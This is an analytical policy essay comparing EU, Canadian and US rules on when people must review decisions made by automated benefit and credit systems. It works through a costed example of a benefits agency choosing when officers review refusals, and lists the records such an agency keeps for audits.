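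Paragraph 5 may also be distinctive for the number of people it requires rather than for when they must act. If so, the absence of a similar rule elsewhere means only that a benefits agency doesn't need two officers to confirm each output. Whether it needs one still depends on risk, autonomy and context. The exception for police and border agencies fits this interpretation, since it removes the requirement for "separate verification by at least two natural persons" and leaves the rest of Article 14 in place.

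In any case, the lack of a general rule in Article 14 is weak evidence of what the drafters intended, because the article covers medical devices, exam marking and credit scores. The drafters may have omitted one because no single rule would suit all these uses, not because they considered requiring a prior human decision for each and rejected it.

### Who has to decide under other laws

Most of the text fits the reading that Article 14 governs what a system must make possible, while other laws determine who has to decide. Paragraph 1 covers the system's design, and paragraph 4 covers how the provider supplies it. Someone at the agency must be able to overrule the software, and Article 26 requires the agency to give this job to a suitable person, but neither provision transfers the power to decide a benefit claim from software to an officer or the other way round.

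For decisions about individuals, the main EU rule on that question is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

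Article 22 is therefore a rule about who decides, and it provides for review afterwards where software may decide alone. A familiar weakness is that an organisation can add a person to the process and argue that the decision is no longer based solely on automation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union made that argument harder to sustain in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. One lender received a poor score for an applicant and refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it cited trade secrets and described its method only in general terms. It also argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision.

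The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give. The Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a person doesn't have to object before it applies.

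A benefits agency may therefore need more than an officer's signature. If a vendor's software scores a claim and officers refuse almost everyone with a low score, the score could count as the decision, and the agency would need a law that authorises it. SCHUFA concerned two separate companies and a loan, so it leaves some doubt about whether the same applies when an agency produces and uses the score itself. Such an agency would still have to show that its officers are meaningfully involved, and the Dutch and Spanish regulators have issued guidance on this.

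The Court did not explain how much a lender must rely on a score for that reliance to count as strong. The share of cases in which a lender follows the score won't settle this, because the score may be accurate and the lender may have reached the same decisions without it.

Europe and the United States now have three tests of how much an output matters, and careful human review affects each one differently.

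| Test | Who applies it first | Effect of careful human review | Consequence if the output meets the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A principal basis (OMB memorandum M-25-21) | The agency that uses the AI | Can take the use outside the test, on OPM's reading | Minimum practices apply |
| Material influence (AI Act, Article 6(3)) | The provider | Usually none | High-risk duties apply, including oversight |
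| Drawing strongly on a score (GDPR, Article 22) | The organisation that controls the data | Can take the decision outside Article 22 | The decision needs a legal exception |

An agency with careful officers avoids the restrictions in Article 22 of the GDPR but keeps its duties under the AI Act, which is a sensible combination.

National law can go further or make room for automation. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated administrative decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgment. Germany's rules on social benefits procedure allow one if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Neither test depends on the decision's impact. A very large payment could pass the first test if it were purely arithmetical, while a small grant that depends on an official's judgment could not. This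 is a serious alternative to Canada's approach because it is based on what a person would contribute to the decision.

Reading Article 14 as a rule about capabilities shouldn't let a provider supply an override button and ignore whether anyone could use it in time. Paragraph 1 requires effective oversight, and paragraph 3 includes measures for the deployer to carry out. If the software sends a refusal within a second of scoring a claim, nobody has a chance to disregard it. If the risk calls for a person to act first, the provider has to design a pause into the process. Another law determines whether that person must make the decision or only has the chance to stop it.

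### How far Canadian and American rules can help

A Canadian policy and an American memorandum have no authority over the Court of Justice, which interprets EU legislation from its wording, context and purpose. A 2019 Treasury Board directive is not evidence of what the European Parliament meant in 2024. A lawyer could cite Canada's impact levels as an example of a workable system, but a judge could ignore them without making a legal error.

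The rules also apply to different organizations. The Treasury Board can require a department to have officers decide claims, because the same government employs those officers and can pay for more. The EU Act applies to companies that develop software and have no control over their customers' staffing. It also applies to banks and private employers, where no statute gives a particular official the power to decide. The reversibility argument still applies to a bank, since someone refused a mortgage can lose a house, but the argument from lawful delegation mostly does not.

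An AI system in a product may make no single final decision that a person could approve. An AI component in a surgical robot, for example, may adjust the robot's movements many times a second, and the surgeon oversees it by watching and taking control. Article 14 has to cover both this and the refusal of a benefit with the same words, which excuses some of its vagueness.

Europe's high-risk class also doesn't correspond to Canada's top two levels. Canada's immigration department rates its visa-sorting system at Level II, where software may decide without a person. Annex III includes systems that help authorities examine visa applications, so a similar European system would probably be high-risk. Equating "high-risk" with "Level III or above" would therefore require a final human decision in cases where Canada doesn't.

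### When the duties begin

The official text confirms that the European Parliament and Council postponed these rules by amending Article 113. The sections containing Articles 6, 14 and 26 apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to systems covered through the product rules in Annex I from 2 August 2028. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments were published on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July.

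The wording of Article 14 has not changed since 2024. The European Commission marks every amended passage in its online copy of the Act, and Article 14 has no marks. The amending regulation also leaves Article 6(3) and Article 26 unchanged.

Many systems will have longer than the headline date suggests, because the Act treats those already on the market differently.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
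|---|---|
| First supplied for an Annex III use on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Already supplied by then and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |
| Already supplied by then and intended only for private users | Only after a significant design change |

Whether a system counts as older depends on when the provider first supplied that type and model, not on when a particular customer bought it. An agency could therefore buy benefit software in 2029 that the provider first sold in 2026, and neither of them would have to meet the high-risk duties until August 2030 if the design had not changed. A bank could keep using an unchanged older credit-scoring system indefinitely without meeting those duties. This gives providers a reason to put products on the market before December 2027 and to avoid improving them significantly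 afterwards, even though the software may need correcting.

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, and the amended AI Act states that it does not affect the GDPR, apart from two provisions on data use. For at least the next year, Article 22 and national law will therefore mostly determine when a person must be involved. In November 2025, the Commission proposed separate amendments to the GDPR that would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. They would also let an organisation treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. These amendments were not part of the regulation that took effect in July 2026, so agencies need to check their progress before relying on the present wording.

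### What guidelines and standards could borrow

The Commission published its draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to finish the guidelines by the end of the year. They will not be binding and cover only whether a system is high-risk. The Commission plans to issue further guidelines on the requirements themselves, and these should cover Article 14.

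The Omnibus could make those further guidelines more useful because it added Article 26 to the Commission's mandate, which previously covered Articles 8 to 15 and 25. The Commission can now explain in one document what a provider must make possible and what the deployer's staff must do with it. The amendments set no deadline for this guidance, although they ask the Commission to have its support measures ready in due time.

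Technical standards will matter at least as much to providers. Once the Commission has published a harmonised standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can presume that its system meets the requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, but no final version seems to be available. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were delayed. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for a more open process on 27 November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Openness is particularly important for oversight, because a committee that decides what counts as an effective override is making a choice about people's rights as well as engineering.

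The standard should probably leave the question of who must decide to national law, since national laws differ and a provider can't control them. It can require software to support whichever rule applies. For example, it could require a system to hold an outcome until an officer releases it, to let an agency send all refusals to a person but not all approvals, and to hide a recommendation until the officer has recorded a provisional view. It could also require logs of the documents that officers open and a safe way to add test files with planted errors, so that an agency could check how well its officers catch mistakes without paying for a new system.

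The guidelines could supply the criteria for choosing among these settings. Canada's directive provides two, reversibility and duration. The repealed American memorandum M-24-10 adds a duty to identify which decisions the AI may not take without additional human oversight, and asks whether a person could intervene in time. German law adds whether the decision needs judgment. A provider could apply all of these criteria to each kind of outcome instead of grading the system as a whole. The same software might then approve routine claims by itself, hold refusals for an officer and never stop an existing payment without hearing from the claimant.

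Experience in both countries also shows the risk of relying too heavily on a single threshold. A deduction for mitigation can bring a Canadian system below the threshold for a final human decision, and American agencies can take a system out of the high-impact category by finding that its output is not a principal basis for a decision. Article 6(3) creates a similar threshold, since providers assess for themselves whether their systems are subject to all the high-risk duties. If the guidelines on oversight added a second threshold within the high-risk class, providers would have a reason to describe their systems' effects as reversible. Criteria that require an explanation are harder to game than a score, but also harder to enforce.

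Agencies could give that explanation in an assessment the Act already provides for. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe how they will carry out human oversight. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, must produce a template questionnaire. Three questions would cover most of what Article 14 leaves open: which outcomes can take effect before a person has looked at the case, what that person sees and how long they have, and what the agency can still correct if the outcome was wrong.

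## A worked example: one benefits system under all three sets of rules

Suppose the software in the disability example handles 10,000 applications a month, including renewals from current recipients. It reads the form and the medical reports, scores each applicant's capacity to work, and recommends 8,000 approvals and 2,000 refusals. Of those refusals, 100 are wrong. All the volumes, error rates, times and costs in this example are assumptions.

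### The duties side by side

The table assumes that the Canadian department's system is at Level III, the American agency's system is high-impact, and the EU's high-risk duties already apply.

| | Canada | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Publish the AIA, test for bias, get a peer review and the deputy head's approval | Test the system, complete an impact assessment and have an official accept the risk | Assess the effects on fundamental rights, check that the system is registered and assign trained overseers |
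| During the decision | People act at set intervention points, and an officer decides every application | Oversight suitable for the use, at no fixed moment | Overseers can override or stop the system, and applicants know that the agency uses it |
| After the decision | Explain each refusal and how to challenge it; monitor outcomes | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate; monitor performance | Keep logs for at least six months; monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a risk |
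| Judgment involved | Whether the score reaches Level III | Whether the output is a principal basis for decisions | How to read Article 14, and what other laws require |
| If the answer is different | At Level II, software may decide alone | The minimum practices don't apply | The agency may or may not need a check before refusals take effect |

In Canada, the score determines how many officers the department needs. With the 95 raw points from the earlier example, the system is at Level III, and officers must decide all 10,000 applications. If the department earns the deduction for mitigation, the system falls to Level II, and the directive allows any of the timings compared below.

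An American agency probably couldn't leave the high-impact category just by having officers independently review every recommended refusal if the software approved the other 8,000 applications by itself. The software's output would be the only basis for those approvals, and granting a benefit also has a legal effect. Officers would need to justify the approvals too, which at six minutes each would take at least 800 more staff hours a month, so following the minimum practices could easily cost less.

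One of those practices is the impact assessment. Vought's memorandum requires the agency to compare the software's expected benefits with the agency's current process, and someone who did not help develop the software must review the assessment. An official must then sign to accept the risk before the software is launched, but the memorandum does not require a signature to refuse a particular claim.

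The European classification is the least doubtful of the three. The European Commission's draft guidelines list invalidity benefits among the essential benefits that Annex III covers. Under those guidelines, software is high-risk if it recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefits. The Commission would exempt a tool that only summarised medical reports, provided the case handler had to review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It would not exempt software that flags suspicious applications for an officer to investigate, because a flag can delay or suspend someone's benefit.

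The EU rules are less clear about when an officer must review a refusal. Of the three readings of Article 14, only the one with an implied grading would itself require an officer to check refusals before they take effect, at least where back payments could not repair the harm. The agency must comply with the GDPR and national law under any reading, so it makes sense to first check whether any law allows software to refuse this benefit.

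Two duties in the European Commission's *Article 26* could also require the agency to stop using the system altogether. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that it finds missing from the EU database. Deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An agency that discovered 100 wrongful refusals a month would at least have to consider whether the second duty applied.

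### Three timings compared

Suppose an officer spends six minutes on each case and corrects half of the wrongful refusals they review. If the agency relies on appeals, 200 people appeal each month, including 30 of the 100 it wrongly refused.

| Timing (all figures assumed) | Cases reviewed | Staff hours | Wrongful refusals corrected | When the correction comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers decide every application | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | Before the refusal takes effect |
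| Officers decide only recommended refusals | 2,000 | 200 | 50 | Before the refusal takes effect |
| Officers review only appeals | 200 | 20 | 15 | After payment has stopped, or has failed to start |

Having officers decide every application takes 800 more hours than having them decide only the refusals, and it corrects no additional errors because the example so far contains no wrongful approvals. If each officer works 125 hours a month, the agency would need eight officers instead of fewer than two.

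Appeals take the fewest hours per correction, about 1.3 compared with 4 for reviewing every refusal, because wrongly refused claimants are more likely to appeal. They make up 15% of those who appeal but only 5% of everyone refused. However, appeals leave 85 mistakes uncorrected, and the 15 people who win may have gone without money for two months.

Reviewing every refusal, instead of only those that are appealed, takes 180 more hours and corrects 35 more mistakes. If an officer's time costs $50 an hour, the agency pays an extra $9,000, or about $257 for each additional person who gets the right decision. Because the benefit is worth $900 a month, the agency would struggle to argue that this costs too much.

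The agency would keep its appeal process in any case. Officers who review the refusals first still miss 50 wrongful ones. If 15 of the people affected appeal and half win, the total number of wrongful refusals corrected rises to 57 or 58. The total could be somewhat lower, because a mistake that one officer missed is probably harder than average for the next officer to see.

An agency with spare hours should have a second officer review the refusals before it has officers decide the approvals. For decisions with legal effects, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends independent oversight by more than one person. Two officers who each catch half of the 100 wrongful refusals would together catch 75, if their mistakes were independent and somebody settled their disagreements correctly. This would take 400 hours, plus time to settle disagreements.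 The total would probably still be well below the 1,000 hours needed to decide every application once.

### Which assumptions change the choice

In the base case, having officers decide the recommended refusals works best. The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each figure is the number of wrongful decisions corrected, except in the last row, which gives the number of people who keep their homes because of the review.

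| Assumption | Every application | Refusals only | Appeals only | Does the choice change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 50 | 50 | 15 | |
| Officers spend one minute before the decision and catch 10% | 10 | 10 | 15 | Yes, appeals correct more |
| 80 of the 100 wrongly refused people appeal | 50 | 50 | 40 | No |
| The software also wrongly approves 80 people | 90 | 50 | 15 | Perhaps, for approvals |
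| 20 of the 100 would lose their homes before an appeal ended | 10 | 10 | 0 | No, and appeals alone become much harder to defend |

The one-minute review reduces the time spent on refusals from 200 hours to about 33. It corrects fewer mistakes than the appeals do, assuming appeal officers still take six minutes. In general, appeals correct more mistakes if

share of wrongly refused people who appeal × catch rate on appeal > catch rate before the decision.

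In the base case, the left side is 30% × 50%, or 15%. An agency that reviews refusals beforehand therefore has to catch more than 15% of the wrongful ones to do better than its own appeal process. Catch rates in the experiments varied too much with the task for an agency to assume that its officers will exceed that rate.

A rushed review can also look efficient. It takes about 3.3 hours per correction, compared with 4 for the six-minute review, so a manager who tracks only that figure would prefer it, even though 90 wrongful refusals go out instead of 50. The 33 hours spent on rushed reviews would be enough for six-minute reviews of 333 refusals. If the agency could choose refusals with an error rate of at least 6%, instead of the average 5%, officers would correct at least as many mistakes as they would by rushing through all of them. However, at Canada's Level III, a department could not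 leave the remaining refusals to the software.

EDPS (2025) defines oversight as effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. The one-minute review has some impact, since it corrects ten mistakes, but the agency could hardly present it as the main protection for the other 90 people.

A higher appeal rate alone does not change the choice. Even if 80 of the 100 wrongly refused people appealed, appeals would correct 40 mistakes. They would match the earlier review only if all 100 appealed. The result could change if appeals also became more accurate, for instance because claimants pointed out what the software had misread. If 80 people appealed and officers caught 70% of the mistakes, appeals would correct 56, though those 56 people would still have had to wait for their money.

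Wrongful approvals are the best reason to check the other 8,000 cases, because people rarely appeal against getting a benefit. Suppose 80 of the approvals are wrong and officers catch half. Checking all the approvals costs $40,000 in staff time, but if each mistake would otherwise have run for a year, the 40 corrections save $432,000.

But the agency could start the payments first and check the approvals during the following month. It would lose an extra $36,000 on the 40 wrongful approvals it found, but 7,920 people with valid claims would not have to wait. Some people might have to repay money they had already spent, which is a real harm, so the agency could decide not to recover the first month's payment.

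Officers can also do harm by checking approvals. If they wrongly overturned 1% of the 7,920 correct approvals, they would refuse 79 people who were entitled to the benefit, more than the 50 people whose wrong refusals they corrected. An agency that checks approvals should therefore have a second officer confirm any decision to refuse or stop payment.

The prospect of irreversible harm has the strongest effect. If an appeal takes two months and 20 people would lose their homes in that time, reviewing refusals beforehand saves ten of those homes. Appeals save none, however many people appeal, because even a successful appeal comes too late. The one-minute review, which corrected fewer mistakes than appeals did, would still save two homes.

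The agency could instead keep paying everyone who appeals until it decides the appeal. Two months of payments to 200 people would cost $360,000, of which $306,000 would go to the 170 who are not entitled to the money. Reviewing the refusals first would cost only $9,000. More people would presumably appeal if payments continued, and the payments would not help anyone who was wrongly refused and did not appeal.

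Prior review delays decisions. If 5% of refusals are wrong and review catches half of those errors, the earlier formula justifies reviewing refusals only when irreversible harm is more than 40 times as bad as the delay. If all 10,000 applications are reviewed, only 1% of them are wrongful refusals, so the harm has to be more than 200 times as bad. This is another reason to have an officer decide refusals and let software grant approvals that staff check later.

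The American memorandum allows that arrangement, and so does Canada's directive at Level II. In Europe it depends on national law, because an automatic approval may also need a legal basis under the GDPR. At Level III, the Canadian department must have an officer make the final decision on approvals as well. Officers could spend one minute on each approval and six on each refusal, about 333 hours in total, but it would be hard to call most of those approvals an officer's own judgment.

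### The records to keep

An official who chooses one of these timings should be able to explain the choice to an auditor or a court. The following records would cover most questions either might ask.

| Record | What to keep | What would weaken the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The result, the reasons and the evidence for doubtful answers | Unsupported answers near a threshold |
| Moment of decision | Separate times for the recommendation, the officer's decision and the letter | A refusal letter that went out before the officer acted |
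| Reviewer's authority | A named officer, a written power to override and a way to settle disagreements | Only an organisation chart |
| Reviewer's time | Cases per shift, minutes per refusal and documents opened | More than 70 six-minute cases in a seven-hour shift |
| Override data | Accepted and overridden recommendations, with results from planted errors | A low override rate that nobody has investigated |
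| Appeal route | Notices, appeals, waiting times and outcomes | No sample of the refusals that nobody appealed |

The classification file should contain more than the final result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to be ready to provide documents supporting their AIA answers, which matters most when a system's score is close to Level III. An American agency that determines its software is not high-impact must put that determination in writing. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended Article 27 of the EU AI Act, which requires a public body to assess how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect and how it will handle complaints. The body must send the results of this assessment to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment if these details change.

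The agency should keep the calculation behind its timing in the same file, including the catch rate below which it would reconsider. In this example, an official could write that officers will decide refusals beforehand because the agency expects them to catch half of the wrongful ones, and that it will reconsider if tests show they catch less than 15%. An auditor could then compare the expected rate with the test results.

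Spain's AEPD recommends that organisations record in their data protection impact assessment how far people are involved in a decision and at what stage. The assessment describes the planned process, so the benefits agency also needs time stamps from individual cases to check that officers follow it.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many organisations offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It would want to see a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, what triggers an intervention, how they can escalate a problem, and a record of what happened. Most of this is easy to write down before launch but would be difficult to reconstruct after a complaint.

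The EDPS recommends limiting the workload for each shift and giving people no other tasks while they oversee decisions. Its checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a formal compliance test, but an agency elsewhere could use it too. If a reviewer had to check 100 refusals in a seven-hour shift, each would get 4.2 minutes, so the agency could no longer justify its choice with figures for a six-minute review.

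The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse overrides, and to use patterns of disagreement to improve training and the system. In the example, officers who caught half of the wrongful refusals and made no mistakes of their own would override 2.5% of the recommended refusals. If the override rate fell to 0.5%, the agency should check the review times and the results from planted errors.

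It should also sample finished decisions, including approvals. The EDPS gives 10% of the logs as an example. With officers deciding the refusals, a random sample of that size would contain about 195 final refusals, of which about five would be wrong. These could include refusals that people never appealed, which the appeal records miss.

EU deployers must keep logs for at least six months, but that may be too short for a disputed refusal. In Canada, the court did not decide Mehrara's case until the year after she challenged her refusal. Unless data protection law requires earlier deletion, the agency should keep the logs of each refusal until the time limit for challenging it has passed or, if it is challenged, until the last appeal is over.
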